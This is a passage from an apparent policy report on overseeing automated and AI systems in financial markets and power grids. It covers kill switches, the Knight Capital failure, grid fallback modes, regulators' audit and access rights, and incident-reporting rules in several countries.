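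The Treasury then named Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical third parties, and oversight of them began on 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, followed on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). That was within the committee's deadline. Pressure from the MPs may have helped, but the Treasury might have reached the same decisions without it. It was already gathering evidence in April and expected to make its first decisions that year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*).

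None of the nine companies is mainly a developer of AI models, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to them. The oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial sector, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. It is also meant for services that fail or suffer disruption, so it would do little if 100 funds used the same model and all sold at once while the model was working perfectly.

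Parliament voted for the power about three years before any supplier came under it. The executive was responsible for the delay, and another vote on the same power would not have shortened it unless the law had set a deadline. A select committee can question officials and publish its findings, but it can't set a deadline because it can't impose legal duties. To do that, MPs need legislation. A Financial Services and Markets Bill was going through Parliament in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Catch-up On Financial Services Regulatory News* (2026), so they had an opportunity to propose some.

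### Approval, visibility and remedy

People who see a gap in democratic oversight often merge three complaints: no elected representative approved the system beforehand, nobody outside the operator can see what it is doing now, and the people it harms can't obtain redress or get the system changed. The table separates these complaints for four systems.

| System | Approval by elected members | Continuing visibility | Remedy |
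|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego's streetlights, 2016–2020 | Yes, unanimous | Poor; police use stayed unknown for months | The mayor eventually switched off the sensors |
| Nasdaq's AI-timed order | No; SEC staff approved it | Good for the SEC, which can inspect every version | Traders can stop using it |
| AI trading agents in the UK | No | Partial; surveys and ordinary supervision | Weak if careful firms all sell together |
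| Hypothetical load-shedding controller | No | None, unless the operator publishes its records | Doubtful; there may be no decision to challenge |

A parliamentary vote could give approval, but only to what the members understood. San Diego's council, for example, approved streetlights without discussing their cameras. A vote also means less if the system keeps changing, because members who approved a model in January have not examined the version in use by June.

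Even an informed vote can be unfair. Suppose a city council with one member for each of ten districts votes on a controller that disconnects the same outlying district whenever power must be cut. The other nine districts would benefit. If their members vote for it, the controller will have democratic approval, but the outlying district will still lose power every time. Its residents need a limit on repeated cuts, or a right they can enforce in court against the majority.

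Visibility requires somebody to produce information regularly and somebody else to read it, and a vote doesn't ensure either. The Bank and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years, and trading agents could spread from two firms to 50 between surveys. The FCA also says that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses, which should alert the regulator sooner. MPs can summon officials whenever they like, but they have to know what to ask about, and they will learn of these incidents only if the FCA tells them.

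Redress can be slow even when the authorities know about the harm and who caused it. In July 2026 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee about a compensation scheme, unrelated to AI, for customers whom lenders had treated unfairly over car finance. Three of about 111 lenders and a consumer group had challenged the scheme in court, and part of it was on hold. Some customers had already waited for years. Rathi said that if the challengers won, a new scheme could take another year of consultation and another year of litigation, according to Beyond the Vote's *Work of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). Savers who lose money because AI agents at many careful firms sell at once would be worse off, because they might have nobody to claim against.

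A parliamentary vote can even take away people's right to sue. In *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981), people who lived near a refinery in Wales complained of smells, noise and vibration. The House of Lords held that, because Parliament had passed an act authorising the refinery, neighbours could not sue over any nuisance that was an inevitable result of running it. A statute that authorised a load-shedding controller but did not provide for compensation might leave residents of an outlying district in the same position.

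### Fixed rules never had a vote either

Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that Congress never voted on the 7 per cent threshold for trading halts, and that Parliament never voted on the grid frequency at which streets lose power, 48.8 Hz, or on which streets those are. If the public has lived with those rules for decades, it seems odd to demand a vote now because the software is more capable.

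But people may have accepted the rules partly because they seldom noticed them. Few households know that relays can disconnect them automatically, and fewer know where they come in the order of disconnection. Britain handles long electricity shortages more openly. A government emergency code divides most customers into lettered blocks that lose power in turn, and households can look up their letter. They never voted on their block, but a vote matters less when people can see the rule and it spreads the cuts among them.

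AI's ability to learn changes the argument mainly if the learning continues after approval. A controller that engineers train once and then freeze will follow the same policy next year, much like a fixed threshold. If they retrain it every week, its policy may change, so its approval has to rest on limits that stay the same, as the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's model does.

How much discretion a system has matters more than whether it was trained. A circuit breaker has one trigger and one response, so anyone who approves the rule has approved everything it can do. Someone who approves a controller that can disconnect any district has approved a very wide range of outcomes, some of them unfair. The same problem can arise without a learned controller. A company could have a learned model draw up a list of districts to disconnect once a year and load the list into ordinary relays. A law that applied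 only to learned controllers would not cover those relays, even though the model had determined who lost power.

A learned controller is more opaque than an engineer's list, although its opacity is easier to reduce than it looks. The list is readable in principle, but residents can't read it if the company keeps it private. A learned controller has no list to read, but its owner can test it in simulated emergencies and publish the results. The same test would work on the engineer's list. Suppose a city has ten districts of equal size, and each emergency requires the controller to cut power to one of them. Over 10,000 simulated emergencies, an even split would be 1,000 cuts per district. If an outlying district loses power 4,000 times, councillors can see the pattern and demand a reason without understanding how the controller works.

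## Can a kill switch stop such a system safely?

A kill switch immediately stops an automatic system or cancels its orders. Whether it is safe to use depends on what happens next. A firm that stops its trading program still owns the shares the program bought, and if a grid company stops a controller, something else has to control the grid. The table compares four kinds of switch.

| Target | Who can use the switch | What happens next |
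|---|---|---|
| One firm's orders | The firm; often also its broker or the exchange | Waiting orders disappear, but completed trades stand |
| One exchange | The exchange, through a preset rule or a decision by staff | Trading may carry on at other exchanges |
| A whole market | Usually a preset price rule; in the US, the SEC as well | Nobody can trade, including people who urgently need cash |
| A grid controller | The grid company's control room, and perhaps the supplier | Power keeps flowing, so another controller or a person has to take over |

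Shutting down one exchange does not necessarily stop trading in the shares listed there. On 8 July 2015, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for more than three and a half hours because of a software problem, but investors kept trading the same shares on other US exchanges. This was convenient because the fault was in one exchange's computers. If it had been in a widely used trading agent, the agent could have moved to the other exchanges too.

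### Existing duties for trading firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they are connected to. Firms must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, so that they can stop one faulty program without stopping everything else.

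According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any group of them.

RTS 6 also requires safeguards that work before anyone uses the kill switch. Software must block orders with extreme prices or sizes. It must also count how often a trading strategy has repeated itself and, after a set number of times, disable the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts about unexpected trading must reach staff within five seconds. The firm must be able to shut down its algorithms without disrupting the market, and it must test its arrangements for doing so every year. An orderly shutdown matters most for firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, because other traders rely on those offers.

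The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and they appear in the FCA's *Resilience of trading systems*. A firm can't easily avoid them by having a person approve what an AI agent proposes. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA's February 2026 briefing for national supervisors generally counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any single feature of an order, even where people intervene (ESMA, 2026). The briefing isn't binding (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*), but supervisors will probably follow it.

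The US Market Access Rule of 2010 focuses on prevention by requiring brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the broker or a customer. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight Capital was subject to this rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012.

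### Why nobody stopped Knight Capital

The fault at Knight Capital began with a server that still held an obsolete function. The function had once stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and never retested the rest. When 212 customer orders reached the system, the server filled them and kept trading. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

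Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. If the loss had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, at roughly $10 million a minute, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This is a rough estimate, because the positions may not have grown steadily and part of the loss came later, as prices moved and Knight got rid of the shares.

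Staff had several chances to stop it. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the obsolete function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm when trading exceeded it, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

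Knight also had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the obsolete function too, so they began to make the same mistake. Going back to the previous version did not make the system safe because that version contained a fault that nobody had tested for.

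A button that only cancelled waiting orders would probably not have helped Knight much. Most of the damage was in completed trades, and the servers would have kept sending new orders until someone disconnected the system from the market.

An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner than a person. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Assuming a steady rate, the firm's unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million every second, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

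At Knight's average rate, the faulty servers would have made about 7,400 trades before RTS 6's five-second alert appeared. If staff then took a minute to decide, the firm would have lost another $10 million or so. That is far less than the $460 million it did lose, but staff can only act that quickly if the person who gets the alert has permission to disconnect the system before anyone knows the cause.

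The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the Market Access Rule against Knight. The firm had a legal duty to prevent the error, every reason to stop it, and staff who could see it happening, but stopping it still took 45 minutes. A law that only requires a firm to have a kill switch therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in time.

### A switch for the whole market

All these duties fall on individual firms and are designed for a failure at one of them. They offer little protection if 100 funds run the same model and all sell together. The Bank of England's idea of market-wide guardrails might fill that gap.

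The idea is at a very early stage. In her speech, Breeden listed the need for guardrails as one of several questions that the Bank's simulations with other central banks could explore. She did not propose a trigger, name anyone who would hold the switch or ask for a new legal power. Her speech was more tentative than Computer Weekly's June 2026 headline, which reported that the Bank was exploring trading "kill switches" to contain AI meltdowns.

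The trigger would be hard to design. An ordinary circuit breaker needs only price data, but a switch aimed at faulty AI also needs a way to detect which orders come from AI and whether that AI is faulty. A large fall in prices is not evidence enough of either, since it could be a sensible response to terrible news.

Stopping only the AI agents could also make a fall worse. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 shares and buy 800, and AI agents account for 600 of the sell orders and 560 of the buy orders, counted in shares. Without the agents, there are 400 shares on sale and buyers for 240, so demand covers only 60% of the shares on sale, down from 80%. Stopping everyone avoids this problem, but existing circuit breakers already do that, and a badly chosen threshold can speed up selling, as China's breaker seems to have done in 2016.

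Speed is another difficulty. The Bank and the FCA run an AI Consortium of people from banks, technology companies and universities, co-chaired by Breeden. At its meeting on 9 February 2026, members discussed whether AI agents might speed up decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers could no longer keep up, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some members also worried that a kill switch might stop something essential, for example by shutting off one system and impeding payments across the financial system.

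These are the views of individual members, not the Bank's policy. Some members asked whether AI creates any risks that ordinary algorithmic trading does not, and others replied that AI is less predictable and operates at a larger scale. Knight's rule-based software did its damage faster than staff could respond, so speed alone is not a new problem. But AI could add the risk of a fault that appears in many firms at once, which no single firm's switch can stop.

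The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June show that the consortium's group on contagion had distinguished fast failures from slow ones. Their example of a fast failure is an outage at a shared supplier that spreads trouble within minutes. In a slow failure, many firms gradually make similar errors, and the pattern may become visible only when someone compares the firms. A kill switch is no use against a slow failure until someone has made that comparison.

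Another group proposed that firms decide in advance how to recognise each type of failure, what minimum evidence they need, and which control will contain it. Knight had no such plan. For a market-wide switch, the Bank would need to settle the same points before a crisis, and it would have to collect evidence from many firms within minutes. Until it can do that, a temporary limit on how fast each firm can sell may be more practical than a switch for AI, because it would slow a run without anyone having to prove the cause.

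### Switching off a grid controller

A power grid can't close for the afternoon the way a stock market can. Suppose customers in one county use a steady 20 MW. At noon their solar panels produce 18 MW, so a learned controller has stopped a local 10 MW hydropower plant to avoid a surplus. The line to the main grid can carry 15 MW into the county but only 5 MW out. A dispatcher notices the controller behaving oddly and switches it off.

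If the kill switch leaves the equipment as the controller set it, the line isn't overloaded until evening. The solar panels then produce nothing and the hydropower plant is still off, so the line has to bring in 20 MW, which is 5 MW more than it can carry. If the switch instead restores the normal settings and restarts the hydropower plant, the line is overloaded immediately, because 8 MW flows out of the county.

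A simple rule avoids both overloads by running the hydropower plant whenever solar output is below 10 MW and stopping it otherwise. Such a rule can serve as the fallback mode. It may waste more energy than the learned controller, but engineers can check in advance that it keeps the line within its limits.

With a virtual power plant, the switch could cause an emergency. If batteries and cars are supplying 2 GW and someone turns them all off at once, the grid loses as much power as a large power station supplies. On the grid in the earlier worked example, that would lower the frequency to the load-shedding threshold in about five seconds. If the devices instead reduced their output by 100 MW a minute, the shutdown would take 20 minutes, and other generators could replace the lost power.

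Some fallbacks activate automatically. A grid company could set the hypothetical load-shedding controller to act at 48.9 Hz and leave the ordinary relays set to 48.8 Hz. If the frequency is falling by 0.25 Hz a second and the controller fails to act, the relays start disconnecting customers 0.4 seconds after it should have. The relays can't stop the controller from disconnecting customers unnecessarily, so the company would also need a separate fixed limit on how much demand the controller can cut.

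### What the guidance recommends

Nine security agencies from seven countries recommend such fallbacks in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that run physical equipment, from power stations to traffic signals. The agencies advise owners to make sure that any process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend limiting how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, and say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

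Some equipment now comes with AI built in, and a grid company can't switch off a feature it doesn't know about. CISA and its partners therefore suggest contracts that make the supplier disclose AI features and give the operator control over when to disable them. Some of this equipment also needs an internet connection to work, so they advise asking whether the product can run on the company's own premises without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If it can't, an outage at the supplier would shut the AI down, so the fallback has to start without the supplier's help.

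Manual control works as a fallback only if staff can still do it. To keep them in practice, the agencies recommend training them to check the AI's output against other sensors and to know what to do when the output is wrong. A company could also switch the controller off on a quiet day each month and run the grid without it. The grid would be slightly less efficient that day, but the exercise would also expose problems like Knight's obsolete function, which had gone untested for seven years when it ran.

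This guidance is voluntary. Another proposal, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), appeared on SSRN, a website for research papers that have often not had peer review. According to the Center for International AI Governance and Innovation, whose founder helped develop the framework, it is mapped to a catalogue of attacks on AI, the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk, and industrial security standards, including NERC's mandatory ones for the North American grid. A utility might find this convenient because it could add checks on AI to security work it already has to do. But the mapping creates no new duty, and cybersecurity standards mainly address attacks, while what happened in the county with the hydropower plant did not involve an attack.

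Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to override the system's output, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state". For grids, requiring a safe state is better than only requiring a switch. However, the Act doesn't define a safe state for each kind of system, so the supplier will largely decide what it means, ideally with the grid company.

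Article 14 will apply to safety components in electricity supply and road traffic from December 2027, but not to most trading agents, and probably not to a traffic optimiser like Pittsburgh's Surtrac. Surtrac had a sensible fallback even without such a law, because engineers could restore each junction's old signal timings.

### Who should hold the switch?

A kill switch lets a system run until someone objects, whereas democratic approval usually has to come before it starts. That person has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and be willing to take the blame for stopping something useful.

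Of those who hold a kill switch, the operator can usually act fastest, but it may not want to. Knight Capital wanted to stop its software as soon as it understood the problem. But a fund doesn't want to stop an agent that is selling ahead of everyone else in a crash, and a grid company has little reason to stop a controller that keeps the grid running by repeatedly cutting off the same outlying district. In both cases, the people harmed are outside the company that holds the switch.

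A public authority can act for those people, but it is slower, may know less, and could misuse the power for political ends. US law deals with the risk of misuse by dividing the power. The SEC can suspend all trading on a stock exchange for up to 90 days, but only if the President confirms that he or she does not object. This gives an elected official a say in the most drastic halt but leaves the regulator to decide whether to start one. The arrangement suits a crisis that lasts days, but it would be far too slow for a faulty controller on a grid, where the control room has to be able to act alone.

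A kill switch lets even an elected official choose only between on and off. San Diego's mayor had the streetlight cameras turned off, but that did not settle who could use the footage or for what. Likewise, switching off the load-shedding controller would not make power cuts fair. The relays would again cut power in the order on the engineers' list, which might also put the outlying district first. Whoever approves the controller should therefore also approve the order the relays follow when it is off.

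The power to restart a system may matter more for democratic control than the power to stop it. Under RTS 6, a designated employee of the firm can turn a disabled trading system back on, which is reasonable for a program that has repeated itself too often. A legislature could require a power company to get the energy regulator's consent before restarting a controller that has wrongly disconnected thousands of homes. Montana has similarly written duties for AI-controlled infrastructure into state law. The control room could still stop the controller immediately, and the tested fallback would keep the grid running while the regulator examined what went wrong. If the company had no fallback it could rely on for several weeks, the regulator would be under heavy pressure to consent at once.

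## What would audit rights and regulator access reveal?

If a power company needs a regulator's consent to restart a controller, the regulator must be able to find out what the controller did. It may have regulator access, a legal power to see a system's records, design or live behaviour. A law or contract may also create an audit right, a power to inspect a system and its supplier, directly or through an independent examiner. The information either one provides can range from one line in a list to a live feed from the control room.

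### What each kind of access can answer

The table applies six forms of access, from the shallowest to the deepest, to the hypothetical load-shedding controller.

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Does the company have such a controller, and who supplied it? | How it behaves |
| Documents | What is its goal, and who approved it? | Whether it does what the documents describe |
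| Decision logs | Which districts did it cut, when, and on what readings? | What it would do in an emergency that hasn't happened |
| Testing | What would it do in the emergencies the testers thought of? | The ones they didn't think of |
| Source code or model | What limits did the programmers write, and is this the version the testers saw? | Often, why a learned model prefers one district |
| Live monitoring | What is it doing now? | Whether anyone can react in time |

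Deeper access isn't always more useful. If 100 funds run the same trading model, an examiner could read all of one fund's code without learning that the other 99 use it too. The examiner could find that out quickly from a list of each fund's suppliers.

Logs help only if someone can connect an entry to a decision. When Guda and colleagues used AI agents to check credit applicants' identities, the system logged the agents' calls to other software, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace those calls to particular cases. One agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results, so no single record explained an outcome. The consultants concluded that they had to record the messages between agents and link each to a case number. A grid company would have the same problem if one program forecast demand, another ranked switching plans and a third carried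 them out.

Even perfect logs may contain too few emergencies to show whether a controller treats districts unequally. Suppose a controller has to cut one of ten equal districts each time, and it picks the same outlying district 40 per cent of the time. Over ten emergencies, that district would lose power about four times. But if the controller chose at random, there would still be about a one in eight chance that some district was cut four or more times, so the log would justify suspicion but not much more. Great Britain had automatic load shedding in May 2008 and then not until August 2019, and at that rate ten emergencies would take about a century.

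Testing gets round this because a simulator can produce thousands of emergencies in a day. If a controller handles 3,000 of them without a serious mistake, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies of the same kind. The result doesn't cover emergencies unlike the simulated ones. A simulator that left out the small generators, or the trains that shut down below 49 Hz, would have missed much of what went wrong that day in 2019.

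### New York asks for a list

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission voted to make the state's utilities report on their use of AI every six months. The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, and officials called the effort one of the first of its kind in the United States.

The order covers electricity, gas and water companies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that each must file a complete inventory of its uses of AI and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will then compare those with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. This gives the commission access to an inventory and documents, the two shallowest levels of access. The accounts of the order don't mention decision logs or tests.

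The 60 days ended on 16 November. National Grid had told WXXI News it would provide the inventory, but there seems to be no public account yet of what it or any other company filed.

A lot will depend on how the companies read the commission's definition of AI. It covers any machine-based system that can, for goals set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes an ordinary relay that disconnects customers when the grid's frequency reaches a set level, since that is a decision that affects a real environment. The companies will probably leave relays out because nobody in the industry calls them AI. But a relay can have the same effect on a household as an AI system, so an inventory meant to show what can cut people off would need to include relays.

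The definition also puts predictions, recommendations and decisions in one category. Most of the examples that regulators and companies have given are advisory or clerical. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment problems early. If a utility listed 80 such uses and one program that can open a switch without approval, a reader could easily miss that program unless the company had to mark which systems act by themselves. The review will look at how companies use AI and at its type, such as machine learning or generative AI, according to WXXI News, but a system's type doesn't determine whether a person approves its actions.

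Reporting every six months also leaves a gap. If a company lets its advisory software start carrying out small switching plans the day after it files, the change could go unreported until the next inventory, almost half a year later. Requiring companies to report that particular change within a few days would close most of the gap and add very little work.

Still, an inventory is a sensible first step, because it would be hard to write good rules without knowing what AI the companies have. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said AI may bring net benefits to New Yorkers but also carries risk. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

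### Connecticut's better question

On 13 October Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, petitioned the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. The Greenwich Free Press article *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reproduces much of their case. They want each company to report its policies, the objectives of every AI system and the level of human oversight. The request covers grid operations, storm response, metering and outside suppliers.

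Adding each system's objective and oversight to the inventory would make it far more useful. If an entry gave the objective as "minimise power losses" and the oversight as "none before action", an expert could see that outlying districts might lose power first.

The petition offers little evidence of harm from AI control. In one of its examples, a California utility's AI forecast wildfires a tenth as large as the ones that followed, which is a failure of advice rather than control. But the request is modest, and not knowing how utilities use AI is a good enough reason to make it. Tong said his office knew that the utilities used AI but not where, why or how. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reported that the petition cites public statements by the power companies Avangrid and Eversource. If the state's attorney general has to rely on what companies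 say publicly, an ordinary customer has little chance of learning more.

The regulator does not appear to have announced whether it will open the review.

### Auditing the supplier

A company can't give a regulator information that its supplier withholds. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, funds, exchanges and other financial firms since January 2025, addresses this through the firms' contracts with technology suppliers. Under Article 30, a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must let the firm, an examiner it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier and take copies of relevant documents. A fund whose trading depended on an outside AI model would need these rights in the contract before signing it.

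The right to audit is weaker in practice than on paper. A small fund has almost no bargaining power over a cloud company with thousands of customers, and few staff who could assess what an inspection showed. DORA lets a firm and its supplier agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. Several firms can also share the cost of one audit, which is probably the better choice for small firms.

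DORA's registers of technology contracts may turn out to be more valuable than its inspections. Every firm must keep a register and give it to the authorities on request. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities combined these registers to work out which suppliers the whole sector relied on, which no single bank could have done from its own contracts. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical providers, including Bloomberg and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

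One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical provider. It can demand documents and inspect premises. A provider that obstructs it faces a penalty of up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with sales of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, that would be up to €2 million a day. The penalty is only for withholding information, and a provider can decline a change the authority recommends and explain why. The authorities can then publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the service.

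The UK's regime for critical third parties, which now covers nine companies, applies directly to suppliers. They have to test their resilience, assess themselves every year and report serious incidents, and regulators can demand information or commission an outside expert. The resulting information should show whether a cloud service would recover from a failure, but not why a model running on it produced a signal to sell.

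Both regimes cover only finance. A French bill that the National Assembly passed at first reading on 17 November 2026 would partly cover other sectors. It would make supply-chain security an explicit duty for more than 18,000 companies in 18 sectors and require their managers to approve and supervise the measures, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). Someone at each company would then be responsible for asking questions, but this duty doesn't give the regulator a right to inspect the supplier's model.

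### The fight over source code

US regulators once tried to get much deeper access. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed rules called Regulation AT. Firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep their source code, with a history of changes, and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it on request.

Most of the objections were to the words "on request". US agencies usually obtain this kind of material through a subpoena, a formal demand that a firm can challenge in court before it hands anything over. Trading firms said their code was their most valuable secret and that the proposal took away their chance to challenge a demand for it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, made the same objection. The firms also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Earlier that year, officials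 had discovered that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people from the agency that manages federal staff.

In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners to obtain source code. Giancarlo dissented because a vote would still bypass the subpoena process. In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposed rules and put forward broad principles instead, which require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. The CFTC can still obtain source code by subpoena.

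The objection about due process was a good one, and the CFTC could have met it with little loss by dropping the right to see code quickly and keeping the requirement that firms preserve it. Investigators rarely need code within hours. The SEC took more than 14 months to publish its findings on Knight Capital, so a few weeks in court would hardly have mattered. Preserving the code was more important, since a subpoena is useless if the firm has overwritten the version that caused the crash.

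A regulator that held copies of every large firm's trading code would be a very attractive target for hackers. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that hackers recently used AI in a major attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Inspectors could avoid creating such a target by reading the code at each firm instead of taking copies.

The dispute looks slightly dated for a learned controller. Source code would have been very informative at Knight, where comparing the eight servers would have shown that one had missed the update. But a learned model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training, perhaps millions of them, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model favours one district. A regulator would learn more by running the model on its own test cases and recording the answers. This could be done in a sealed environment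 on the firm's machines, so the firm would keep its secrets.

The firm could cheat by supplying a better-behaved version of the model for the test. The regulator can make this harder by recording the model's hash at the test and later comparing it with the hash of the model in use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the model. The firm would therefore need a new test, or at least a new record, after each retraining.

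### Registering algorithms in India and traders in China

India and China both collect information before trading starts, but India's system centres on the algorithm and China's on the trader.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, set out rules in February 2025 for algorithms that retail investors use through their brokers. Brokers register each algorithm with the exchange, and its orders carry an identifier, so the exchange can trace a flood of bad orders to the algorithm that sent them and block only that one. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they exceed ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set.

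SEBI also separates algorithms whose logic the user can see and reproduce from "black boxes". Anyone who provides a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a report on each algorithm and register it again if its logic changes. A learned agent would almost certainly be a black box. If it were retrained weekly and each retraining counted as a change of logic, its provider would have to register it 52 times a year. Nasdaq, by contrast, retrains its order-timing model weekly under a single SEC approval. India's approach gives the exchange more chances to examine an algorithm, but its staff would probably stop reading 52 nearly identical filings a year.

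Under Chinese rules in force since October 2024, investors who trade shares by program must report their account and fund details, type of strategy, maximum order rate, and the name and developer of their software before they begin. High-frequency traders, which the exchanges define as accounts that send or cancel at least 300 orders a second or 20,000 a day, must also report the location of their servers and submit test reports and a plan for system failures.

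A broad strategy label reveals little about how an agent will behave in a crash. The developer's name is more useful because it could show that many funds had bought the same program. But it might not show that 100 funds had each written their own program around the same language model, unless funds also had to state on the form what their programs rely on.

EU trade reports also don't show regulators when several funds use the same model. When an algorithm makes an investment decision, the firm's report of the trade must include a code for that algorithm. But each firm makes up its own codes, so the same supplier's model appears under a different code at every fund. A common identifier for the underlying model would fix this without disclosing anything about how the model works.

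### Reporting what went wrong

Regulators can choose when to inspect, but they receive incident reports after something has failed. In the UK, operators of essential services have had to report serious incidents to their regulators within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would shorten the first deadline to 24 hours for serious attacks and toughen the penalties for operators that miss it. ITPro reports that the bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT.

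The bill was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November, and still described the bill as proposed legislation on 28 November.

Ministers strengthened the bill to address AI late in its passage. On 12 October the government said it would look at how operators could report near misses, and that two public bodies were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details will come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to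 enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Near misses are worth including because serious grid failures are too rare for a regulator to learn quickly from those alone.

A cybersecurity law may not cover the failures that matter most here. A learned controller can cut power to the same district every time without being attacked, and its owner may not consider this a failure. A hundred funds selling together would not count as a security incident either.

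Basing reporting rules on results avoids this problem. US electricity companies must tell the Department of Energy within an hour if they shed 100 MW or more of customers' demand to protect the grid, whether the cause was a storm, a hacker or faulty software. The department publishes summaries. If the form included a question about whether software had chosen which customers to disconnect, it would cover the hypothetical controller without a new definition of AI.

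The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also bases reporting on what happened, but its threshold is high. Suppliers of high-risk systems must report within two days if a system causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2019 power cut in Great Britain lasted about 45 minutes for most customers, so it probably wouldn't have qualified. Suppliers must also report serious harm to someone's health, but they have longer to do so.

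The French bill would create a single window for reporting to the authorities responsible for cyber security, data protection, banking and financial markets, so a company that has just lost control of a system would not have to fill in four forms. Companies would send an alert within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, ChannelNews reports. Sharing one window could also help the authorities notice when a bank and a power company report the same faulty supplier on the same morning. The bill still has to go to a joint committee of both houses.

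### Who else gets to see it?

Most of this information reaches only the regulator. New York's utilities report to a commission whose members the governor appoints. The state's legislators can read whatever the commission publishes, but neither Utility Dive nor WXXI News mentions any duty to brief them. Officials also receive the reports to exchanges in India and China and the supplier registers under DORA. The EU's AI Act does not require registration of infrastructure AI to be public. The UK's cyber bill would make technology providers tell their customers about significant incidents, but the customer may be the grid company, in which case households would still not be told.

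After several outages disrupted air travel, banking and email across the United States, the Connecticut state senator Bob Duff said "we don't know" whether the country was under attack or it was all a coincidence. Duff and a fellow Senate leader, Gary Winfield, have asked the utilities to testify at an informational hearing next year, according to WSHU's *CT legislators want assurances utility companies are prepared for service outages* (2026). Joe Bazeley, the chief information officer of Fairfield University, said he had seen no breach disclosures after the outages and thought an attack unlikely. Breach laws cover stolen data, so they would not require a company to explain a failure in which no data was stolen.

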